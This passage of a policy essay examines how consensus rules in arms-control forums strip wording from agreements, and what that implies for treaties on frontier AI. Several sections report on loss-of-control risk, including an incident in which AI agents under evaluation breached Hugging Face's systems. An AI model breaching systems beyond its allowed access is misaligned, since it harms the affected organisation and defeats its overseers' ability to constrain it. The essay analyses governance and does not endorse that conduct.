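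A resolution on the illicit trade in small arms is a clearer case, although it is not about new technology. The Assembly adopted it without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved it by 178 votes to 1, with no abstentions and only the United States opposed, according to the Japanese news report *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Under consensus, the American objection would have blocked a text that no other voting state opposed.

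Votes can also produce texts with thin support. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the governance of civilian AI by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which calls for protecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant gives 42. Only about two in five UN members voted for the draft, which was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

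Less than a week before the committee's vote, Russia insisted in Geneva that decisions on autonomous weapons be made by consensus. Governments seem to favor consensus most when they don't have enough votes to win.

### Five treaties that left a blocked forum

Supporters of a blocked text can also take it to another forum, as they have done with five arms treaties since 1996. The last column shows how the Assembly voted in December 2025 on its yearly resolution about each treaty, as recorded by Reaching Critical Will.

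| Treaty | Who blocked it, and where | Where the text went | Adoption vote or signatures | Major powers outside | Assembly vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | India, in the Conference on Disarmament | General Assembly | 158–3–5 | India never signed; the United States and China have not ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification | 176–1–3 |
| Landmines (1997) | Several military powers, in the CCW | Talks led by Canada, concluded in Oslo | 122 signatures in two days | United States, Russia, China, India | 159–1–19 |
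| Cluster munitions (2008) | Several military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, in the CCW | Talks led by Norway, concluded in Dublin | 94 signatures in two days | United States, Russia, China, India | 138–2–35 |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Iran, North Korea and Syria, at a UN conference | General Assembly | 154–3–23 | Russia and India never signed; the United States signed but renounced it | 153–1–22 |
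| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Nuclear-armed states, in the NPT and the Conference on Disarmament | Conference convened by the Assembly, with voting | 122–1–1 | All nine nuclear-armed states | 119–45–12 |

Governments drafted both the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty under a consensus rule and moved them to the UN General Assembly only for adoption. In August 1996 India blocked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, from approving the test ban. Australia then submitted the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within weeks. All five NPT nuclear-weapon states signed it, since they had helped to write it.

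But consensus had already shaped the text. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. Several nuclear powers had insisted on including India and the other states with nuclear capabilities, and India gave this clause as one of its reasons for objecting. The vote ended India's veto over adopting the treaty, but each of the 44 could still prevent it from entering into force by not ratifying it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

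For landmines and cluster munitions, supporters left the CCW much earlier and wrote the rules among themselves. CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines in May 1996 but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign one. The Oslo conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so the other states did not need US consent. They refused when the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The treaty was a total ban, but the largest military powers did not join.

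After the 2008 treaty banned cluster munitions, the United States and others proposed a weaker CCW protocol in 2011 that would have restricted some of them and allowed others. About 50 states objected, mostly because they had already banned these weapons and didn't want a second treaty that legitimized some of them. The consensus rule let them block the protocol and so protect the stronger rules already in place.

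Of the five, the treaty that nuclear-armed states did not help draft has by far the most opponents in the Assembly, with 45 votes against the 2025 resolution.

### What happened to states that did not join

The test ban treaty has the most impressive record. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, nearly all of them before the treaty. In the 25 years after its adoption, the only countries to test were India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed it. The United States and China kept to moratoriums without ratifying it. However, Washington, Moscow and London had stopped testing by 1992, so the treaty may mainly have preserved a halt that had already begun.

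American policy on landmines has both tightened and loosened. Congress stopped exports in 1992, before the ban. In 2014 the government limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. It dropped this limit in 2020, restored it in 2022, and approved a shipment of mines to Ukraine in 2024. The market had some effect on cluster munitions. Textron, the last American manufacturer, ended production in 2016, citing the political climate as one reason. Yet the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023, and Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both kinds of weapon there on a large scale.

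States outside a treaty can also put pressure on its members to leave. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and that year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would withdraw from the landmine ban. All five border Russia, which has joined neither treaty. When war seems possible, a state finds it hard to stay in a treaty that a dangerous neighbour has never joined. This is probably the best practical argument for trying to bring in the main users of a weapon.

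The evidence from the nuclear ban treaty is weaker. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. The 75 parties warned about AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems and called on the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which boycotted the meeting, to ensure human control. Supporters had lost this subject at the NPT conference in May, but they got it into this conference's declaration.

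Melissa Parke, president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. She pointed to a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear-test veterans and a broader French compensation law, both within the previous two weeks. The timing suggests a link, but both governments had faced such claims for years, and neither step affects weapons or command systems.

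States outside a ban respond to it most readily when others can see what they do. Seismic stations detect nuclear tests, and mines leave casualties. Few people can observe how much a general relies on software during an alert, and RSIS notes that nuclear states have consistently been reluctant to reveal details of their command systems. A norm of human control will therefore be harder to enforce through embarrassment than a norm against testing.

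### Procedures short of leaving

Governments don't have to choose between accepting a veto and moving to another forum. Several procedures lie in between.

| Procedure | Rule that permits it | Main reason it is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to set an amendment aside | Rule 74 of the General Assembly, on adjourning debate | Many forums decide procedure by consensus as well |
| Consensus minus one | A 1992 decision of the European security conference, now the OSCE | Applies only to gross violations; a single ally can restore the veto |
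| Opt-out | Article 4 of the CCW, which lets parties choose among protocols | Does not reassure a state that fears the rule's effect on others |
| Chair's summary | None needed; the chair issues it in his or her own name | Creates no agreed language |
| Majority request for a CCW conference | Article 8 of the CCW | The conference would probably still need consensus to adopt a protocol |
| Vote at a CCW review conference | None; the rules set no majority | The parties would first have to agree to allow votes |

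The best-known recent success came in September 2024, when the Assembly met to adopt the Pact for the Future, a broad set of commitments with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Russia proposed a late amendment saying that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved to take no action on the amendment. Rule 74 allows at most two speakers on each side before such a motion goes to a vote. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

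The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. Russia distanced itself from the text but did not request a vote on it, after the procedural vote had shown that it would lose. A procedural vote can therefore help preserve formal consensus on the document itself.

This would work less well elsewhere. NPT conferences decide procedural questions by simple majority, so they could set an amendment aside in the same way, but a government that lost the vote could still object to the final document. The CCW decides even procedural questions by consensus, so Russia was able to hold up the agenda in November.

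In 1992 the members of the European security conference adopted a narrower rule, consensus minus one, which let them act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. They used it to suspend Yugoslavia that July. Thirty years later they could not use it against Russia for invading Ukraine, because Belarus would have objected. The rule was meant to punish misconduct and would be difficult to adapt to drafting, because a state that refuses a sentence has not violated any commitment.

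The CCW's opt-out is the best evidence of why governments block. A country can join the convention by accepting any two of its protocols and can ignore the others. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind Russia only if Russia ratified it, yet Russia opposed negotiating one. It must have been worried about something other than its own legal duties. Most likely it feared that, even if it opted out, a protocol would change how other states, and perhaps courts and manufacturers, judge weapons that Russia intends to use.

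Chairs' summaries are common at preparatory meetings, but supporters of contested language rarely settle for one at a review conference. A summary can preserve a paragraph on human control for later reference, but opponents can dismiss it as one diplomat's opinion.

Article 8 of the CCW comes closest to a majority route. As Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains, any party can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the others for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 of 128, he must convene a conference open to all states. By early September, Human Rights Watch had reported 70 parties in favour of negotiations, so supporters seem to have had a majority two months before the review conference.

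But adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus, so even if supporters outvoted Russia on holding the conference, Russia could veto the result. Some of the 70 parties that favoured negotiations in principle might also have refused to support a move against Russia and the United States. The route still has some value, since opponents would have to explain publicly why they were blocking a finished text.

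### Does consensus keep the powerful states in?

The main argument for consensus is that a rule changes little if the states that own the weapons do not join it. Landmines are the best evidence for this. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which have the largest stocks, all stayed out of the 1997 ban. But all five are bound by the CCW's weaker amended mine protocol of 1996, which requires, for example, that anti-personnel mines be detectable.

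Consensus also gives a text authority, because a government that let it pass cannot easily call it the position of a rival bloc. The Russian draft on AI governance will have trouble gaining that authority after 57 states voted against it. Resolution 80/23 has a similar weakness, because six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it and the other three abstained.

Critics respond that consensus often keeps states in talks that produce no rules. The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since the test ban. According to a United Nations transcript, New Zealand's delegate to the First Committee in 2025 blamed the Conference's working methods, "especially a strict consensus requirement even for procedural matters". The delegate also accused some states of abusing consensus to keep observers out.

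Governments can also use a forum to prevent action elsewhere. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for weapons treaties, accuses the United Kingdom of this in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025). In May 2025 Britain helped to lead a statement calling the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress on autonomous weapons, and Article 36 thinks the statement was meant to discourage talks in New York. Four months later, when 42 states said they were ready to negotiate in the CCW, Britain did not join them. Article 36 can only infer Britain's motive. It also predicted that Russia, the United States or others would probably veto negotiations or insist on something less than a legal instrument.

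The landmine case suggests that the two approaches can support each other. Consensus talks produced modest limits for the main users, and a separate treaty banned mines for the states willing to join it. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could try the same. The risk is that the consensus forum produces nothing and delays a separate treaty, as has happened with nuclear disarmament in Geneva.

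### How much of the loss is due to the rule

Nearly all of the 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 belong to the NPT, and only nine states voted against. By this rough calculation, if the parties had voted the same way in May 2026 under the treaty's unused two-thirds rule, the paragraph on human control would have passed easily. Their choice to decide by consensus instead therefore accounts for its omission.

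Even without the consensus rule, the nuclear-weapon states would have made no commitment. A vote would have produced a paragraph addressed to these five states, four of which had just opposed similar language. Supporters would have gained only wording to cite in 2031.

A vote in the CCW would have been closer. In September, 70 of the 128 parties wanted negotiations, which is a majority but not two-thirds. Under a two-thirds rule, they could have won only if at least 23 of the other 58 had abstained or stayed away. By November, supporters may have made up two-thirds of all parties. Under a simple-majority rule, the parties would have adopted a negotiating mandate, and Russia and the United States would then have had to decide whether to take part. The Assembly adopted its 2025 resolution on the biological weapons convention without a vote, so there is no comparable evidence for the talks on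 that convention.

Wording is lost only when a state objects and the majority is unwilling to vote, so it would be a mistake to divide the blame between the consensus rule and the objectors into percentages. A change of rule would have saved most of the wording deleted in 2026. A change of policy in Moscow and Washington would have been the better remedy, because it would have saved much of the wording and also given it some effect on the weapons.

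## What this record implies for agreements on frontier AI

Most international bodies that deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already work without a formal veto. A UN panel publishes scientific reports without needing governments' approval. Summit hosts write declarations that states can decline to sign, and the one binding treaty applies only to states that ratify it. Yet most of the wording on severe risks disappeared from the main AI summit declarations between 2023 and 2026. Hosts may therefore weaken a text to attract governments that have no power to block it, and a different voting rule would solve only part of the problem.

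### How the existing bodies decide

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to review research for governments. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve as individuals. They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add shorter briefs, but their remit excludes military AI.

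The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Six months later, when the Assembly appointed the AI panel's members, the United States asked for a vote and lost 117 to 2, with two abstentions. Paraguay cast the other vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and its sister forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate". If the appointments had required consensus, that objection could have left the panel without members.

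The panel has since written bluntly about frontier risks. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the accompanying press release, warns that stopping this incident does not mean people can reliably control AI agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

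The sister forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary in their own names rather than a negotiated final document, so no government could formally veto a sentence.

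Even so, the chairs did not include severe risks among the four areas where they saw views converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four as AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation. At the same meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed the need for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript.

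Governments may have had other priorities. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

Negotiation over wording will probably begin in 2027. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The founding resolution sets no decision rule for these talks. If the chairs seek consensus, any participating government could keep frontier risks out of the result. The General Assembly will then use that result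 in its review of the Global Digital Compact, where a majority could restore the subject. That review may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only binding treaty in this group. Its ministers can open a treaty for signature by a two-thirds majority, so a single member cannot formally block one. The convention requires parties to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no specific rules for frontier models. Negotiators excluded national defence and let each party either apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or deal with them through other measures. That choice matters for frontier AI because companies build nearly all of the models.

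Albania's signature of the Council of Europe's AI convention in June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states, to enter into force, and countries that did not help negotiate it can join only after it does, so China's absence is not yet a refusal. The Council of Europe announced that the European Union ratified the convention in May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan as having signed without ratifying. The United States was among the first to sign, in September 2024 (Eunews, 2024), but ratification looks unlikely under an administration whose technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted in The Daily Tribune's *AI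 summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*).

| Body or meeting | Can one state block? | Document | Frontier risks | Who objected or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | Annual report and briefs | Discussed in detail, including loss of control | United States and Paraguay voted against its members |
| Global Dialogue, 2026 | No; nothing to adopt | Chairs' summary | Not among the four areas of convergence | United States took part at working level |
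| Bletchley summit, 2023 | No, but it can refuse to sign | Declaration, 29 signatories | Misuse and loss of control | United States and China both signed |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Same | Leaders' declaration, 11 signatories, and a wider ministerial statement | Promise to define thresholds for severe risk | China |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Same | Statement, 61 signatories | Almost nothing | United States, United Kingdom |
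| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Same | Declaration, about 90 signatories | Nothing | United States and China both signed |
| Military AI summit, Seoul 2024 | Same | Blueprint, more than 60 signatories | Human control of nuclear weapons use | China |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña 2026 | Same | Recommendations, 45 signatories | Loss of control and superintelligence; nothing on nuclear weapons | United States, China |
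| Council of Europe convention | No; two-thirds of ministers can adopt | Binding treaty | General duties to manage risk | United States signed; ratification unlikely |

### Texts that nobody could block

The summits help separate the effect of a veto from the effect of wanting a powerful government's support, because a government that dislikes a voluntary declaration can stay out and the others can still sign it. If vetoes alone caused weak wording, hosts would have little reason to cut anything from these declarations.

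At Bletchley in 2023, governments recognised that substantial risks might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In Seoul the next year, they agreed to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe and to have proposals ready for the summit in Paris. Transformer's *Leaked* quotes both passages and reproduces the Paris draft of 30 January 2025, which contains no thresholds and barely mentions risk.

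France seems to have left catastrophic risks out of the Paris statement because of its own preferences rather than to win signatures. Its summit chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction". France also kept the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment that reportedly led the United States to refuse to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain complained that the statement did not address harder questions about national security.

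India had more success a year later, when the same US administration signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and every G7 country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance. The adopted text, reproduced in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". It also leaves out the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the Paris draft had supported.

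DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's account, says some passages of the summit declaration appear to have been softened under external pressure. Negotiators changed the name of a planned "AI Safety Commons", a collection of shared tools and benchmarks, to "Trusted AI Commons". "Inclusivity" was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech but does not appear in the declaration. DGA Group does not name its sources or the governments that applied the pressure, but the adopted text is consistent with both observations.

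The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already has the new name and does not mention inclusivity. It is almost identical to the text adopted at the summit. The Daily Tribune reported that India delayed publication to "maximise" the number of signatories, and India evidently used the extra time to collect names without further drafting. Outsiders who compared only the last two versions would have missed the earlier weakening of the text.

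The New Delhi case is fairly good evidence that hosts soften texts to attract states that cannot block them, but it isn't conclusive because the United States had other reasons to cooperate. At the summit it promoted exports of American AI, and India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals. The EU signed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some new initiatives because they duplicated UN work, much as governments disassociate themselves from paragraphs in the General Assembly.

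Weaker wording did not win more support from the great powers at the military AI summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The Seoul text of September 2024 called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). The United States endorsed it, but China did not. The text issued seventeen months later in A Coruña, Spain, left out nuclear weapons (REAIM, 2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the new text.

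Other support also fell. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 states present signed at first. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* has since grown to 45, including three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan. None of the three voted for the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, so the omission may have made it easier for them to sign. RSIS puts more weight on worsening relations among the major powers and on the summit's long delay.

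The same text is unusually direct about future AI. It warns of "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods" and names both artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. But it asks governments only to anticipate such advances, whereas a promise of human control over nuclear weapons would have required something from particular states. Governments seem willing to name an extreme risk as long as the text requires little action on it.

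A summit host who wants a powerful country to sign therefore has much the same incentive to cut language as a chair who faces a veto. But unlike the chair, the host can publish the stronger text without that country's signature, as France did.

### Where the comparison with arms diplomacy holds

Frontier AI has several features that made technology clauses easy to remove elsewhere. The burden of an agreement would fall on very few states. The UN panel's first report found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to Tanner and colleagues. Both can do without an agreement more easily than most countries. Judging by submissions to the Global Dialogue, supporters also have other priorities. A coalition that mainly wants training and access to computing might give up a clause on loss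 of control to get them. Disputes over that assistance could also hold up safety rules, as they have held up the science body for biological weapons.

Blocking an agreement on frontier AI is even more attractive than blocking an NPT final document. When a government blocks an NPT final document, the treaty and its inspections remain in force. No comparable treaty limits frontier AI, so after a failed negotiation the leading developers are under no international limits.

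Another difference is that companies do most of the work on frontier AI and can make commitments without waiting for their governments. In Seoul, leading developers promised to write safety frameworks, and CSIS reported nine months later that many had done so. Company commitments can lose content too. In New Delhi, DGA Group reports, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed new commitments to gather data on AI's economic effects and extend tests to more languages. The subject moved away from severe risk even though no company had a veto over the others.

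The biggest difference is speed. The UN panel reported in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that rate held for the five years between two review conferences, complexity would double 8.6 to 15 times, growing 380-fold to 33,000-fold. Over the two years that the expert group on autonomous weapons has to draft its instrument, it would grow 11-fold to 64-fold. These figures only extend a trend, but even the slower rate would take AI far beyond what negotiators could describe in advance.

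An agreement can cope with this by using general terms, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, or by including numbers that can be changed quickly. General terms last longer but leave each state to decide what they require. Numbers are clearer but need a working amendment procedure, and under consensus one government can keep an outdated number in place. Waiting for certainty would not help, since conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use, a warning from the panel reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

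### Five proposed designs

Researchers, companies and officials have suggested several ways to organise an agreement on frontier AI. All of them avoid a universal consensus conference, but each has a stage at which wording could still be removed.

| Design | Voting rule | Where wording could be lost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China first | Both must agree | In the bilateral draft | Distrust may prevent any agreement |
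| Small coalition that others join | Founders agree among themselves | When a powerful latecomer asks for exceptions | The main developers may never join |
| Framework treaty with technical annexes | Each state accepts the framework; a majority amends the annexes | In the framework, which sets what a majority may change | Leading states may refuse to be bound by future votes |
| Agency with a voting board | Majority on most questions | In the founding statute, especially on inspections | The board can rule against a state but not compel it |
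| Separate scientific assessment | Experts settle their own text | When diplomats turn findings into commitments | Governments can ignore it |

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs. Participants in a July 2026 forum, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, had more modest cooperation in mind. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues, such as incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download.

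The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in under two weeks and then opened it to all countries. The theory of veto players predicts that a text accepted by both the United States and China should meet few new objections from governments whose positions lie between theirs. This would hold better for limits on training than for development aid, because a demand for money does not fall between the American and Chinese positions. But either country could still block an agreement, and the forum's participants thought distrust between the two was already constraining cooperation.

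In 2023, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a coalition in which an international organisation would certify countries whose AI rules met common standards. Members would ban imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, which would give other countries a commercial reason to join. Two existing groups show that states will join a club led by one power. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and 29 countries signed an agreement that July to create a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. But both clubs offer members access to technology and require few sacrifices, so they are weak evidence of whether states would join one that restricted them. A coalition might also be tempted to weaken its rules to bring in a major developer. In the landmine talks, the other states faced that choice and refused the American request for exceptions.

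Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI in 2024, with more specific protocols to follow. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has an amendment rule that would suit such a treaty. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed and bind every party to the change. The parties have so far made these changes by consensus, but the others can outvote any government that tries to block one. An AI treaty could put its computing thresholds in an annex governed by the same rule and lower them as more efficient methods made smaller training runs dangerous. However, governments would have to accept the voting rule at the start, when each is free to refuse the whole treaty. An administration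 that rejects global governance of AI would probably see future majorities as a reason to stay out.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's 35-member board decides most questions by simple majority. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China opposed. Eleven months later, the NPT conference president removed a passage on that finding from his draft after Iran objected. An agency can therefore record a conclusion that a consensus conference has to drop. An AI agency would still need access to facilities. Its founding statute would have to grant that access, and the major developers could insist on narrow inspection rights before joining. Creating an agency also takes time; the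 IAEA started work three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

The UN's AI panel already keeps science separate from negotiation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers and an assessment takes six to seven years. Developing countries wanted governments to help guide the AI panel, but richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, separate the two further by declining to make policy recommendations, which they think would politicise the evidence.

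The separation protects the findings but doesn't control how governments later use them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the article that complete isolation can make science irrelevant to policymakers. He also notes that four of the 40 experts work mainly for large US technology companies, and that the panel's quick briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A government that dislikes a finding could use either point to dismiss it. But this is the only one of the five designs that can operate alongside any of the others.

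### One clause under different rules

Suppose a draft agreement contains this sentence: "Each state will give the others 30 days' notice before anyone on its territory starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations." A training run is the computation that produces a model, and an operation is one arithmetic step. Whether the clause stays in the final text depends on who must agree to it.

Suppose every government at a consensus conference accepts the clause except the United States, which fears revealing commercial and military secrets. It values the rest of the document at 1, would lose 4 from the clause, and would lose 1 through criticism if it blocked. By the arithmetic in the earlier example, it would block any clause from which it would lose more than 2, so its threat is credible. The others can delete the clause or reduce the American loss to below 2, perhaps by making the notice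 confidential, requiring it only after the run, or replacing "will give" with "are encouraged to give, on a voluntary basis".

Supporters could also borrow the objector's own words. A US executive order of June 2026 creates a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues describe. A clause inviting other states to set up similar schemes would probably survive negotiation. It would no longer require notice of training, and no state would learn about another's plans, but every government would have endorsed the principle of early access, and supporters could cite it as agreed language.

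The original clause could pass in full in the General Assembly, by about 117 to 2 if the vote resembled the one on the panel's members. The resolution would be a recommendation, so no state would be legally required to give notice. Supporters could instead adopt a treaty by majority, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. If the United States and China stayed out, those states would have at most 10 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers.

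A small coalition makes an accidental objection less likely. If each of ten founders independently accepts the clause with probability 0.99, all of them accept it about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for 128 states. If the United States is a member of each group and has only an even chance of accepting, these figures fall to about 46 and 14 per cent. In the group of ten, the leading developer's attitude then matters more than those of the other nine founders combined.

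| Procedure | What survives | Whom it binds | Share of top-500 AI computing power bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | An invitation to share information | Nobody legally; all governments have endorsed it | None |
| General Assembly vote | The full clause, as a recommendation | Nobody legally | None |
| Majority treaty without the United States and China | The full clause | States that ratify it | At most 10 per cent |
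| Small coalition without the United States and China | The full clause | Its members | Less than 10 per cent |
| Small coalition with the United States | Whatever the United States accepts | Its members | 75 to 85 per cent |
| United States and China alone | Whatever both accept | The two countries | About 90 per cent |

The percentages are rough because they count existing supercomputers, and a company can rent or build capacity abroad. They also change quickly, though the ranking is less sensitive to such changes. The procedures that preserve the full clause cover little of the relevant activity, and those that cover most of it let one or two governments control its wording.

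A coalition without the two leading powers can reach further by making notice a condition of selling AI in its market. The EU's AI Act already works somewhat like this. Developers who want to offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based, must notify the European Commission when the model reaches 10^25 operations. A coalition with a large enough market could probably get notices from American and Chinese companies even if their governments had refused to sign anything. It could not easily reach models that a company uses only internally or that a government keeps for its own use. The agents that breached Hugging Face were still under evaluation at OpenAI, so a rule that depends on market access might not have applied to them.
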